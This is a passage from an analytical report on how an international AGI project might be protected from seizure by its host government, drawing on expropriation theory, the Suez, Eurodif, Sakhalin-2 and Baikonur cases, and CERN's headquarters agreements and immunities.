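Governments leave many militarily important companies in private hands. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which proposes developing AGI through companies with shareholders worldwide, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) considers why AI companies might be treated differently. He notes that American arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing have protected themselves fairly well by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. AI companies could do the same, but they may be more vulnerable because they might make enormous profits and become central to national security. They will probably also employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for putting others out of work.

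All of this would apply to a joint project, and some of its profits would also go to foreign governments, which have no votes in the host country. A politician who proposed taking over a data centre would also hear from far fewer worried workers than one who proposed taking over an aircraft factory, which employs thousands.

A host would also have less control over a joint project than over a defense contractor, and this difference probably matters more. The US government has little need to own Lockheed Martin because it is the company's main customer and already has a great deal of control over it. Bostrom mentions security clearances, limits on foreign ownership and officials stationed inside contractors' plants. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes, but releasing the weights or deploying a model requires a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the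 founding members. Seizing the project would let the United States make those decisions alone and take the other members' share of the profits.

Bostrom thinks that private shareholders could make seizure less likely. If influential people in the host country owned part of the company, they would have their own reasons to oppose a takeover. Foreign companies building in risky countries sometimes bring in prominent local families as partners for the same reason. He counts this as an advantage over a purely intergovernmental project. This is plausible, but a government could buy out its own citizens at a good price and take only the foreigners' shares, leaving the local owners little reason to object. Bostrom sees part of this danger, since he wants the host to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell.

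### Where real governments depart from the model

The formula treats the host as one person with one set of interests, but a minister who faces an election next spring may care little about benefits ten years away, even if the civil service cares a great deal. An official may also gain personally from a seizure while the country loses. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a 2016 Bank of Canada working paper, covers expropriations around the world from 1990 to 2014. It finds that stronger protections for foreign investors went with more expropriation in countries whose governments people saw as highly corrupt, but not elsewhere. The paper attributes expropriation in those countries to illicit deals. The finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that generous treaty terms would protect a project from a corrupt host.

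A change of government can also undo an agreement that suited both sides, and a host is likely to have several governments during an AI project planned to last ten or twenty years. Thomas and Worrall accept that many past expropriations were mainly political, such as those in Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72. But they treat many others as economic decisions, citing research that found that only a small minority of the countries that forced foreign firms out after 1960 did so on a mass scale for ideological reasons. Their theory is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary bargaining, but not to revolutions.

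Nobody would know the true values of G and K either. In the first example, the patient host seizes the project only if it thinks the assets are worth more than 90. Suppose they are really worth 80, but an adviser convinces the president that they are worth 120. The host seizes the project and ends up worse off. Secrecy inside the project makes such mistakes more likely, because officials have to rely on rumours and demonstrations. But if the assets really are worth 120, openness would show the host that it would gain from seizing them.

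Finally, the formula leaves out the risk that another member will seize the project first. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a state may attack because it expects to do better by trying to eliminate a threat than by deterring it year after year. A host could reach a similar conclusion about its partners. Suppose that two members each house half of the chips, and one sees a 20% chance every year that the other will seize the project before it does. Even if it is patient, its d falls from 0.9 to 0.72, which makes cooperation worth only about 18, less than the 40 it could gain by seizing the project. The other host can make the same calculation, so each has good reason to fear the other even if neither wanted to break the agreement.

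A rival outside the project could have the same effect. If the host's generals believed that a hostile country was months from AGI and that the project's board was too slow to respond, they could present a seizure as self-defence. Extra profit from cooperating would do little to change their minds. Proof that the rival was further behind might do more, and so might a board that could decide quickly in an emergency.

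## What happened when hosts took or withheld jointly owned assets?

Governments have faced choices like this before, over a canal, a uranium plant, a gas field and a launch site. These four cases show what the host took, what it lost as a result and how much the foreign owners recovered. None of the owners was an international organisation, so none had the immunities that hosts usually grant such organisations.

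### Suez, 1956

In 1956, the Universal Company of the Suez Maritime Canal ran the shipping route between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. It was based in Paris and had many French shareholders, but its largest shareholder was the British government, which held 44% of the shares according to the official record of Parliament (Hansard, *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement*).

The Suez Canal Company ran the canal under concessions that Egypt's ruler had granted in the 1850s and that were due to expire in 1968. An international convention of 1888 also guaranteed free passage to ships of every country. Neither gave the shareholders much protection, because the company was legally Egyptian and the convention covered the passage of ships, not ownership of the company. The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations argued that Egypt could nationalize the company like any other Egyptian firm and still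 honour the convention.

President Nasser announced the nationalization of the Suez Canal Company in Alexandria on 26 July 1956, days after the United States and Britain had withdrawn their offer to help finance a dam at Aswan. He used a code word in his speech to signal security forces to occupy the company's offices, according to the Wilson Center. The law, published in English by CVCE as *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (1956), promised shareholders the previous day's closing price in Paris. But Egypt would pay only after it had received all the company's property, including assets abroad.

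The law also ordered every employee to stay at work or face prison and the loss of their pension. But in mid-September, the old company withdrew its foreign pilots, who guided ships through the canal. Egypt kept traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits from abroad.

Britain and France failed to overturn the nationalization in court, and in the autumn they attacked Egypt together with Israel. They did well militarily, but American pressure forced them to withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal.

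Frozen bank accounts did more for the Suez Canal Company's shareholders than the 1956 invasion had. By April 1958, the United States and Britain were blocking $280 million of Egyptian assets, according to Time, and the World Bank was mediating. Britain's foreign secretary had described the blocked accounts as "our security" for British claims. That month, Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders £E28.3 million, or about $81 million, and let them keep everything the company owned outside Egypt. The shareholders already had £E5.3 million of the payment, because the company had kept collecting canal tolls in London and Paris. The rest was due in six yearly instalments, without interest. In 1959, Egypt also agreed to pay Britain £27.5 million for other nationalized property (Hansard, 1959).

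Egypt would have taken over the Suez Canal in 1968 anyway, when the canal company's concession expired. Seizing it in 1956 led to a war, and Egypt had to compensate the company's shareholders. Egypt gained twelve years of tolls and a great deal of prestige, and Nasser probably valued the prestige more.

An AI project could copy the Suez Canal shareholders' best protection by keeping money and other property out of the host's reach. Egypt had good reason to keep serving the countries it had just offended, because the canal earned nothing unless other countries sent ships through it. But a host that seized a frontier model could use it at home without selling anything to its former partners. Egypt replaced the canal's pilots within weeks, while no host could count on replacing frontier researchers that quickly.

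### Eurodif, from 1979

From the start, France controlled the plant that it and Iran had both paid for, so it didn't need to seize anything from Iran. Eurodif, a joint venture founded in 1973, enriched uranium in southern France for nuclear power stations. Belgium, Italy and Spain held shares directly. Iran owned 40% of a company called Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Iran's indirect stake was therefore 10%.

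Iran had also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, which entitled it to buy 10% of the output. In 1977, it paid another $180 million for future enrichment. It had contracts for all this, and the French state guaranteed the loan. But French law alone governed the plant, and only France had access to the technology, as Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains.

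Iran broke the agreement first. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its orders and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at the time. Eurodif and Sofidif went to court in Paris, and the court froze up to nine billion francs that France owed Iran under the loan, according to the law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. Iran argued that a foreign state's money was immune. An appeals court agreed in 1982, but France's highest court overturned that decision in 1984 because the money was part of the same commercial venture as the companies' claims. The loan, which might have given Iran some hold over France, became security for French claims against Iran.

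France and Iran reached a partial deal in October 1986, when pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon were holding French hostages. French officials had repeatedly said they hoped Iran would help free the hostages once the loan dispute was over, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. France repaid $330 million in November, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. In May 1987, Iran's parliament approved international arbitration of the dispute (MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987)).

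The final settlement came at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and it remained an indirect shareholder. American consumer prices had risen by about 175% since 1974, so the $1.6 billion bought much less than the original $1 billion would have in 1974.

By then, Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for its uranium. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was under Western sanctions, and it never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif.

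Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Enrichment Dilemma* (2025) gives an account closer to Iran's, in which France refused to supply the new regime after the revolution, reportedly under American pressure. It omits Iran's own cancellation. France had a good case for refusing in 1979, but a weaker one in 1991, when it settled the debt and kept Iran as a shareholder but still wouldn't sell it fuel.

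The refusal did France little harm, but it gave Iran a lasting argument for enriching uranium at home. By May 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran also had other motives for enrichment. Russia has supplied fuel to Iran's Bushehr power station for years without interruption, so foreign fuel was not always as unreliable as Iran claimed.

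The host of an AI project could treat an unpopular member as France treated Iran, letting it keep its shares but denying it the model. A member that already had a usable copy of the weights at home would be better protected than Iran was, because it could keep running the model, whereas a power station needs new fuel every year or two. It would still lose access to later models. That could hurt it more than losing Eurodif's uranium hurt Iran, because under MacAskill's plan the founding members give up training frontier models of their own.

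### Sakhalin-2, 2022

Sakhalin-2 produces oil and gas off Russia's Pacific coast and liquefies the gas for transport by tanker. Until 2022, a company registered in Bermuda operated the project. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, owned just over half of the company, Shell owned 27.5%, and the Japanese trading houses Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned 12.5% and 10%. Shell had been the majority owner until 2007, when Gazprom took control under pressure from the Russian government, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw.

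The partners had a production-sharing agreement, a contract that sets out how companies and a state divide a field's output. Registering the operator in Bermuda also kept the company itself outside Russian law, but the wells, pipelines and liquefaction plant were all in Russia.

On 30 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin ordered the transfer of the Sakhalin 2 LNG operator's property and rights to a new Russian company. The new company would also take over the workforce, according to Energy Voice's *Russia orders new Sakhalin 2 LNG operator to be set up*. The petroleum engineering magazine JPT reported that a Kremlin spokesman denied this was nationalization.

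Each foreign partner had a month to ask for the same percentage of the new company as it had held before. If it didn't ask, or the government turned it down, Russia would sell the partner's share and put the money in a special account. The government could keep that money to pay for unspecified damages, according to The Moscow Times (2022).

Mitsui and Mitsubishi asked to stay, and they kept their shares. Japan bought more of the plant's liquefied gas than any other country, and its government wanted the companies to remain.

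Shell had announced in February that it was leaving. By April, its executive directors had resigned and it had withdrawn its managers and technical staff, according to Argus Media. Shell wrote off $1.6 billion and declined a share in the new company.

In April 2023, the Russian government approved the sale of Shell's 27.5% stake in Sakhalin Energy to the gas company Novatek for 94.8 billion roubles, then about $1.2 billion. OSW (2023) called the decision to pay Shell unprecedented. The sale never went through. In March 2024, the government chose a Gazprom subsidiary as the buyer instead, at the same price in roubles, according to Interfax's *Gazprom replaces Novatek as buyer of 27.5% stake in Sakhalin Energy* (2024). Shell said only that it reserved all its legal rights, according to Gas Processing News' *Gazprom's unit buys former Shell stake in Sakhalin Energy for $1 B* (2024).

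Shell and the Japanese companies held the same kind of shares in the same Bermuda company. The main difference was that Japan wanted to keep buying the gas, while Shell wanted to leave. Russia offered everyone the same terms, which let it keep its best customer and lose only a partner that was already leaving.

A host could divide the members of an AI project in the same way, by moving the data centre into a national company and offering each member its old share. Members with no other access to a frontier model would be tempted to accept, and each one that did would weaken retaliation by the others.

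Running a seized AI project would probably be harder than running Sakhalin-2. The gas plant had been operating since 2009, and in 2022 it produced a normal year's output of about 11.5 million tonnes of liquefied gas, even though Shell's experts had left. An AI project that lost its foreign experts would soon fall behind its rivals. However, a seized model would not need foreign customers, as the gas plant and the canal did.

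### Baikonur, 2022–23

Russia rents the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan under a lease that now runs until 2050. The original lease, at $115 million a year, placed the whole site and the nearby town under Russian jurisdiction, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians, Kazakhs Set Space Base Lease*. In practice, then, Russia is the host for a foreign company that sends a satellite there.

In early 2022, 36 satellites belonging to OneWeb were waiting at Baikonur for a Russian Soyuz rocket. OneWeb is a satellite internet company that the British government had helped to rescue from bankruptcy in 2020. Its launch contract was with the French company Arianespace, which dealt with the Russians, and it had none with Russia itself (Advanced Television's *OneWeb compensated for Russia cancellations* (2022)). The United States, Russia and Kazakhstan also had an agreement to safeguard the technology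 in US-licensed spacecraft at Baikonur (UNOOSA 2012). The agreement may have covered these satellites, which OneWeb had built in Florida, but it did not lead to their return.

Shortly before the launch due on 4 March, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said it would go ahead only if OneWeb guaranteed that the satellites would have no military use against Russia and Britain sold its stake in the company. Britain's business secretary said there was "no negotiation" over OneWeb, and the company's board suspended its six remaining launches from Baikonur (Fortune, 2022). Russia then seized the satellites, and Rogozin said it would keep the launch money too (Telecoms Tech News' *Russian space agency refuses to launch OneWeb satellites*). He also planned to use the rockets for other missions.

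OneWeb recorded a loss of $229.2 million, according to SpaceNews (2022). The satellites accounted for only about $50 million of this. The loss also reflected the postponed launches and prepaid insurance. Arianespace later partly compensated OneWeb for its advance payments.

OneWeb recovered fairly quickly. Its factory could make at least two satellites a day, and the company had another 36 ready soon after it cancelled the launches (Roulette, 2023, *OneWeb 'moves on' from Soyuz-stranded satellites as its network nears completion*). Finding new rockets was harder, but SpaceX and the Indian space agency provided them. The last batch needed for global coverage was due to launch in March 2023, about a year after the seizure. Russia lost a major customer, although sanctions might have ended the business anyway.

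Europe could offer Russia two Soyuz rockets, stuck at its launch site in French Guiana, in exchange for the satellites. *Roskosmos seeks retrieval of Soyuz rockets* (Zak, 2023) reports that in January 2023 Arianespace was exploring a swap. But Russia had customized the rockets for the launch pad in Guiana and couldn't fly them from its own sites. Dozens of Russian specialists would also have needed visas to fetch them.

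Getting the satellites out of Baikonur was no easier. The site had no Russian customs office, so they had to leave through a Moscow airport, but Russia and the West had closed their airspace to each other's airlines (Aviation Week's *SpaceX Steps Up To Help OneWeb Out Of Launch Pinch*). The head of the company that makes the rockets said talks about the satellites would have to wait until the war was over.

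OneWeb's chief executive said in March 2023 that the company had "completely moved on". There is no public sign that the satellites ever left Baikonur. OneWeb's parent, Eutelsat, has since arranged to buy 669 new ones, including 229 ordered in September 2026, according to Airbus (2026).

The same month that OneWeb gave up, Kazakhstan froze property at Baikonur belonging to TsENKI, the subsidiary of Russia's Roscosmos that operates the site. TsENKI had been in a contract dispute with Baiterek, a Kazakh-Russian joint venture that was planning a launch complex for a new rocket. In November 2022, a court at Kazakhstan's international financial centre ordered TsENKI to pay about 13.7 billion tenge, or $29 million.

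In March 2023, Kazakh bailiffs impounded the property of TsENKI, a Roscosmos subsidiary, and barred its local head from leaving the country, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan Impounds Property of Roscosmos Subsidiary* (2023). Orda's *Debts or Incorrect Behaviour* reported that the company also couldn't take its assets out of Kazakhstan, and mentioned suspicions in the press that the debt was only a pretext.

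The dispute ended in a settlement. In May 2023, a judge gave TsENKI permission to appeal so that the two sides could negotiate. They settled in June 2024, and the court cancelled its order that August at their joint request (AIFC Court (2024)). The judgment doesn't include the settlement's terms. In July 2026, Roscosmos said it had no plans to wind down its cooperation at Baikonur (Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026)).

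An AI project might try to protect itself with a lease like Russia's, under which the tenant's law applies instead of the landlord's. Such a lease may not be enough, because in the TsENKI case Kazakhstan could still stop property and people from leaving.

OneWeb's quick recovery is less relevant to AI projects. It lost 36 satellites from a planned network of 648, and its factory could replace them in less than three weeks. An AI project that lost half its chips might need years to replace them. OneWeb's chief executive also wasn't worried about Russia copying the satellites, because a competitor would still need radio frequencies and a supply chain. But a host that copied a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them.

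### Why some owners recovered more

The foreign owners got very different results, partly because of what they still held after the seizure.

| Dispute | Could the party holding the asset use it alone? | What the other side had to bargain with | Result for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez | Yes, with new pilots | Frozen Egyptian money | Compensation, and the company's foreign property |
| Eurodif | Yes, from the start | A claim for repayment and possible help with hostages | Money, but no uranium |
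| Sakhalin-2: Japanese partners | Yes, at least at first | Continued purchases of gas | The same shares in a new company |
| Sakhalin-2: Shell | Yes, at least at first | Very little | A sale price held under Russian control |
| OneWeb | No, not for its intended purpose | Rockets that Russia couldn't easily use | No satellites and no refund from Russia |
| TsENKI | Only with great difficulty | The rockets and staff that kept the site working | A settlement and the end of the freeze |

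The OneWeb case shows that a host may keep an asset it can't use. Russia lost little by keeping the satellites, and doing so let Rogozin make a political point. An AI project therefore can't rely entirely on making its data centre unusable without foreign experts. That would reduce what the host gains from a seizure, but the host might still take the site to stop its partners from using it.

Partners had more leverage when they held something the host would keep needing. Egypt wanted its money back, but once it had paid the shareholders and settled with Britain, that leverage was gone. Russia, by contrast, would need buyers for its gas every year. The rockets in Guiana were a poor hostage because Russia had little use for them, whereas Williamson recommends holding something the other side values.

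Some members of an AI project would be in a position closer to Japan's. The chip-supplying countries in MacAskill's plan could refuse to sell more equipment to a host that seized the project, although a refusal would matter less if the seized model was already good enough for the host's purposes.

Even the successful owners had to wait. The Suez shareholders reached an agreement after 21 months, TsENKI got its court order cancelled after nearly 22, and Iran's dispute with France lasted about twelve years. These disputes were mostly about money, which is still useful when it arrives late, but two years would be far too long to wait for a remedy if a model had been copied.

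### How often governments expropriate

These cases are famous or unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often hosts seize foreign property. In the best-known early count, *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found 511 acts of expropriation in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. Each act could cover several firms in the same industry. Together they affected 1,535 firms, less than 5% of all foreign-owned firms in developing countries.

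If 5% of firms lost their property over those 17 years, the risk to an average firm was about 0.3% a year, or 3% over a decade. Almost nobody remembers the 95% that kept their property, because foreign-owned factories that keep operating don't cause international conflicts.

Relative to their numbers, governments took oil companies, mines, banks and utilities much more often than manufacturers. A mine is hard to move and fairly easy to run without its owner, while many factories depend on parts and technology from the parent company. An AI data centre is as hard to move as a refinery, but it needs specialised chips and skilled staff from abroad.

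Expropriations peaked at 83 in 1975 and then fell quickly. Michael Minor's *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy* (1994) extended the count to 1992 and found that they had almost stopped. Christopher Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (2012), which covers 1993 to 2006, found a modest revival, with oil and mining again accounting for a much larger share of expropriations than of investment. The Bank of Canada working paper on corruption extends the record to 2014.

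In a follow-up article in 1984, Kobrin argued that seizures had declined because governments had become better at controlling foreign firms through taxes and regulation and so had less need to own them. Hosts could still impose worse terms on firms that had already invested (the "obsolescing bargain") without seizing anything. The likely hosts of an AI project also have a great deal of regulatory power, so it too may face coercion more often than seizure.

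The three counts by Kobrin, Minor and Hajzler are also limited to developing and emerging economies, while most of the proposed hosts are rich countries. They exclude cases where a host withheld a partner's share of the output, as France did, or kept a visiting company's equipment, as Russia did with OneWeb's satellites. None of the businesses they cover could have given its host a lasting lead over every other country, as an AI project might.

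## What do headquarters agreements and immunities protect?

An international organisation usually has stronger protection than the shares and contracts held by investors in the Suez Canal and Sakhalin-2, because its host has promised in a treaty to leave its property and staff alone. This treaty, called a headquarters agreement, normally grants inviolability, which means the host's officials may not enter or search the organisation's premises or archives without consent. It also grants immunity, which bars the host's courts and enforcement officers from acting against the organisation, its property or its staff.

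CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a good example because governments created it to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. It has had an agreement with Switzerland since 1955 and another with France since 1965. The usual model for such agreements is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The convention binds every country that has joined it, whether or not the UN has an office there, so it isn't itself a headquarters agreement.

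### Buildings, archives and property

Under the Swiss Federal Council's agreement with CERN, *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), no Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised representative. All documents that CERN owns or holds are inviolable. Its property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference by a public authority, wherever it is and whoever holds it. The 1946 Convention protects the UN's property in nearly the same terms and explicitly rules out interference by legislation.

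Foreign companies get much less protection. Under general international law, a state may expropriate a foreign company for a public purpose if it doesn't discriminate and pays compensation, so disputes after a nationalization are often about the amount. Switzerland has promised not to expropriate CERN at all. A host that made the same promise to an AI project would break it by nationalizing the data centre, even if it promptly paid full compensation.

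*Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025), by two lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains how inviolability differs from immunity. Immunity applies only where there is some link to legal proceedings, whereas officials must respect inviolability whether or not a court is involved. Inviolability also obliges the host to protect the organisation from other people. France accepted such a duty in 1965, when it agreed to protect CERN's French site and keep order there, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Monteil, 1966). This protection helps against burglars and demonstrators, but it also means that the armed people nearest to the site work for the host.

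In Switzerland, CERN's director-general can admit the police to its buildings without asking the member states, although only the governing council or someone it has delegated can waive CERN's immunity from legal action. An AI project with the same rule would depend on one official to keep the host government out, and that official might be a citizen of the host state with family nearby. The project's members could instead require two of its officials, of different nationalities, to agree before anyone from the host government entered a room with access to the weights.

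France gave CERN similar protections in 1965, on condition that it didn't shelter people wanted by the courts. The two sides revised the agreement in 1972, when CERN was building a much larger accelerator on another 411 hectares of French land. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Taittinger, 1972), the old agreement had covered only the plot that CERN leased, while the new one applied throughout France. But the new agreement limited inviolability to buildings, fenced land and underground installations. Under the same terms, the operators of an AI project would want its substation and cooling plant inside the fence so that they were protected too.

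Among its fundamental texts, CERN lists leases with both France and Switzerland, so its hosts are also its landlords. (Germany has proposed a different arrangement for a shared uranium enrichment plant, on land that the International Atomic Energy Agency would administer.)

### Staff and communications

CERN's officials and experts have immunity from the Swiss courts for anything they say, write or do as part of their work. An engineer who refused to give the police a password would be doing her job, so a court couldn't punish her for it. But she would have no immunity if prosecutors accused her of tax fraud or dangerous driving. The agreement explicitly protects visiting government delegates from arrest, but not ordinary staff. Senior officials get whatever broader status Switzerland gives the senior staff of other international organisations.

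CERN's director-general must lift an official's immunity if it obstructs justice and CERN does not need it. A host state could therefore invent a criminal case and press the director-general to lift an official's immunity. The director-general could refuse, because the agreement lets him or her decide whether these conditions are met.

Citizens of the host have less protection than foreign staff. CERN's foreign staff in Switzerland are exempt from national service, but its Swiss staff generally aren't. CERN and Switzerland draw up a short list of Swiss employees whom CERN can't spare, and if Switzerland mobilizes its army, CERN's director-general can ask the government to postpone calling up others. A host with similar terms could draft its own citizens working on an AI project and assign them to the same jobs under military orders. The 1946 Convention exempts UN officials of every nationality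 from national service, although the United States made an exception for its own citizens and permanent residents when it joined in 1970.

Switzerland also promised to make it easy for CERN's staff, guests and member-state delegates to enter, stay and leave, and exempted them from immigration restrictions. For delegates, this applies regardless of their country's relations with Switzerland. In an international crisis, foreign staff and their families get the same help returning home as diplomats. That could matter a good deal if an AI project's researchers wanted to leave after a seizure.

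CERN's 1955 agreement protects its official communications, then mainly letters, telegrams and telephone calls, from censorship, but it does not explicitly ban interception. The 1946 Convention adds the right to use codes and sealed diplomatic bags. An AI project would regularly send copies of a partly trained model to backup sites abroad, so it would need something closer to a ban on interception and on blocking encrypted traffic.

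### The security exception

Article 26 of the Swiss agreement could undo much of this. It says that nothing in the agreement affects Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions for its own security. If Switzerland uses that right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that they can agree on how to protect CERN's interests. France has a similar right under Article XXII of the 1972 agreement. The Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), which deals with the border running through the site, allows each country's civil and military authorities to take whatever security measures they judge necessary. The 1946 Convention has no security exception.

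Lawyers could dispute whether Article 26 would allow Switzerland to seize CERN's equipment. The words "nothing in this agreement" seem to override even the ban on expropriation. But a precaution is normally something a state does to prevent harm, and taking a machine in order to use it hardly fits that description. The duty to consult CERN would also make little sense if Switzerland could take over. The reading that doesn't allow seizure therefore seems better, but officials could act on the other one and leave the legal argument for later.

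CERN has little reason to fear seizure because it does no military work and publishes its results, so a host would gain no secrets by raiding it. In 2010, France, Switzerland and CERN cited Article 26 in an agreement on radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities (Swiss Federal Council, 2010). A frontier AI model would be different because almost any government could plausibly call it a security matter.

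A project would therefore want to remove or narrow the exception. Narrowing it is more realistic, because few governments would agree to host a potentially dangerous system without any right to intervene. The host might be allowed to order a shutdown or evacuate people, but never to copy the weights, run the model or give orders to staff. It could then deal with a real danger but would gain nothing by inventing one.

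### How an agreement ends

Either Switzerland or CERN can ask to revise their agreement. If the talks fail, either can end it with two years' notice. CERN's agreement with France has the same notice period.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a clause much like CERN's in its agreement with Egypt, where it had run a regional office in Alexandria since 1949. After Egypt made peace with Israel, other governments in the region wanted the office out of Egypt, and in May 1980 a WHO sub-committee recommended moving it to Amman. Member states disagreed about whether the clause applied to a move, so the WHO asked for an advisory opinion, which is a court's answer to a legal question and isn't normally binding.

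In *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), the International Court of Justice left the meaning of the clause unsettled but found by twelve votes to one that the WHO and Egypt had to cooperate in good faith under either reading. They had to consult about the conditions of a move, negotiate an orderly transfer that harmed each side as little as possible, and give reasonable notice. The court fixed no notice period but pointed to the notice clauses in other host agreements as a guide. Nobody disputed the WHO's right to choose where to put its offices.

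A host that wanted to end an AI project's immunities legally would thus have to announce its intention and wait. Two years would be long enough to move the weights and most of the staff, and perhaps the chips if another site had power for them.

Notice is less helpful when the project wants to leave because it no longer trusts its host, since it would have to announce the move while its machines were still on the host's territory. The announcement would also end the prospect of future cooperation, which deters a host from seizure in Thomas and Worrall's model. The project should copy its weights abroad before it gives notice or, better, keep an up-to-date copy there from the beginning.

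### Why CERN needed a protocol in 2004

By 2004, CERN had immunities in France and Switzerland, where it had its sites, but few rights elsewhere. That mattered little until it began building the Large Hadron Collider, which needed 1,232 large magnets, each with about twenty major components. More than twenty firms in some ten countries made the components and assembled the magnets, which crossed EU borders repeatedly on their way to Geneva. CERN's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explained in the CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* that this caused costly tax problems, which France and Switzerland couldn't solve for the other member states. Border guards also sometimes stopped CERN employees on their way to work with suppliers.

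The members therefore negotiated a protocol that gives CERN legal status, immunity from national courts and tax exemptions in every member state that ratifies it. The European Space Agency and the European Southern Observatory already had international status in all their member states, according to the CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004). France and Switzerland aren't parties to the protocol, since their own agreements with CERN remain in force.

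An AI project would face this problem as soon as it stored a backup of its weights outside its headquarters country. The headquarters country's promises wouldn't bind the other country, whose police could search the backup site like any other data centre. Every member should therefore grant the immunities in the founding treaty, and any other country that stores equipment or data for the project should grant them too.

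It should do this early, because ratification is slow. CERN's council set up a working group on the protocol in 2001 and adopted the text in December 2003, but the protocol came into force only in 2007, with the twelfth ratification. France can now fill such a gap by decree. Under *Ordonnance 2022-533* (2022), the government can grant an international organisation immunities for up to 24 months while it waits for a treaty, and for another twelve if the two sides have concluded the treaty but it hasn't yet taken effect.

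### Can anyone enforce the promises?

In 1987, the US Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which appeared to contradict the country's headquarters agreement with the UN. The act banned any office of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States from 21 March 1988. The PLO had been a UN observer since 1974 and had an office in New York. The secretary of state had already accepted that closing the office would violate the agreement, as the International Court of Justice's *UN Headquarters Agreement/PLO office* (1988) recounts. But Congress had attached the ban to a law that funded the State Department, and the president signed it.

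Under the 1947 headquarters agreement, unresolved disputes go to three arbitrators. The UN chooses one, the United States chooses another, and those two choose the third or leave the choice to the president of the International Court of Justice. The UN named its arbitrator in February 1988, but the United States did not name one. It said first that it was still studying the situation, and later that arbitration would not be "appropriate or timely" while its own courts were considering the matter.

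On 2 March 1988, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. On 26 April, the court unanimously answered that it did. It held that the United States couldn't avoid a dispute by declining to defend its actions under the treaty. It also held that the UN didn't have to wait for US courts to rule, since the arbitration clause was meant to settle disputes without going to the host's courts first. The headnote to the *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate* (1988) lists the principle that international law prevails over national law. The court didn't decide whether closing the office would break the agreement, because the General Assembly hadn't asked that question.

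The international court gave its opinion in eight weeks, which is quick for such a court, but it was an American judge, Edmund Palmieri, who saved the PLO's office that June. The US government had sued to close the office and had promised to leave it open until he ruled. Palmieri refused to order the government to arbitrate, because he thought that decision belonged to the president and his officials. But he also refused to close the office, as the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) explains. Treaties and statutes have equal rank in American law, and Palmieri held that a later statute overrides a treaty only if the two can't be reconciled and Congress has clearly shown that it wants this. The Act applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", but it mentioned neither treaties nor the headquarters agreement. The government decided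 not to appeal, and the dispute ended without arbitration.

Lawyers call this the "last in time" rule, which Vassallo discusses in a law review article on the case. The rule would give a project in the United States some protection against a president acting alone, particularly if Congress had approved the headquarters agreement, but almost none against a Congress that passed a law naming the project and stating that the treaty no longer applied. The United States would still be breaking international law, but its judges would probably enforce the statute.

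The same headquarters agreement can offer stronger protection in one host country than in another. France's constitution ranks an approved treaty above ordinary statutes, provided the other side also applies it, so a French judge could refuse to apply a later law that conflicted with the agreement. In Britain, courts can't enforce a treaty unless legislation has brought it into domestic law, and Parliament can repeal that legislation.

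CERN's agreement with Switzerland also provides for three arbitrators, but the two sides were to set up the tribunal as soon as the agreement came into force. The UN had to ask the United States to name an arbitrator during a dispute. An AI project could go further than CERN and let an outside body appoint the host's arbitrator if the host failed to do so within a week. It could also give the tribunal power to issue emergency orders.

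Only CERN and Switzerland can bring claims to the tribunal under their agreement, which excludes the other member states and CERN's staff. This could be a serious problem for a project in which the host has most of the votes, as the United States would in MacAskill's plan. If the board needed an ordinary majority to start a claim, the host could block any claim against itself. The founding treaty should therefore let each member bring a claim on its own.

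An international AI project could not sue its host state at the International Court of Justice, because only states can bring cases there. One of the project's member states could sue the host only if both had accepted the court's authority over the dispute. The UN and the WHO could ask the court for advisory opinions, because the UN Charter allows certain UN bodies and agencies to request them. Under the 1946 Convention, the UN and its members must accept such an opinion as decisive in a dispute between them. A project that nine countries set up outside the UN could not request one.

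### Data embassies

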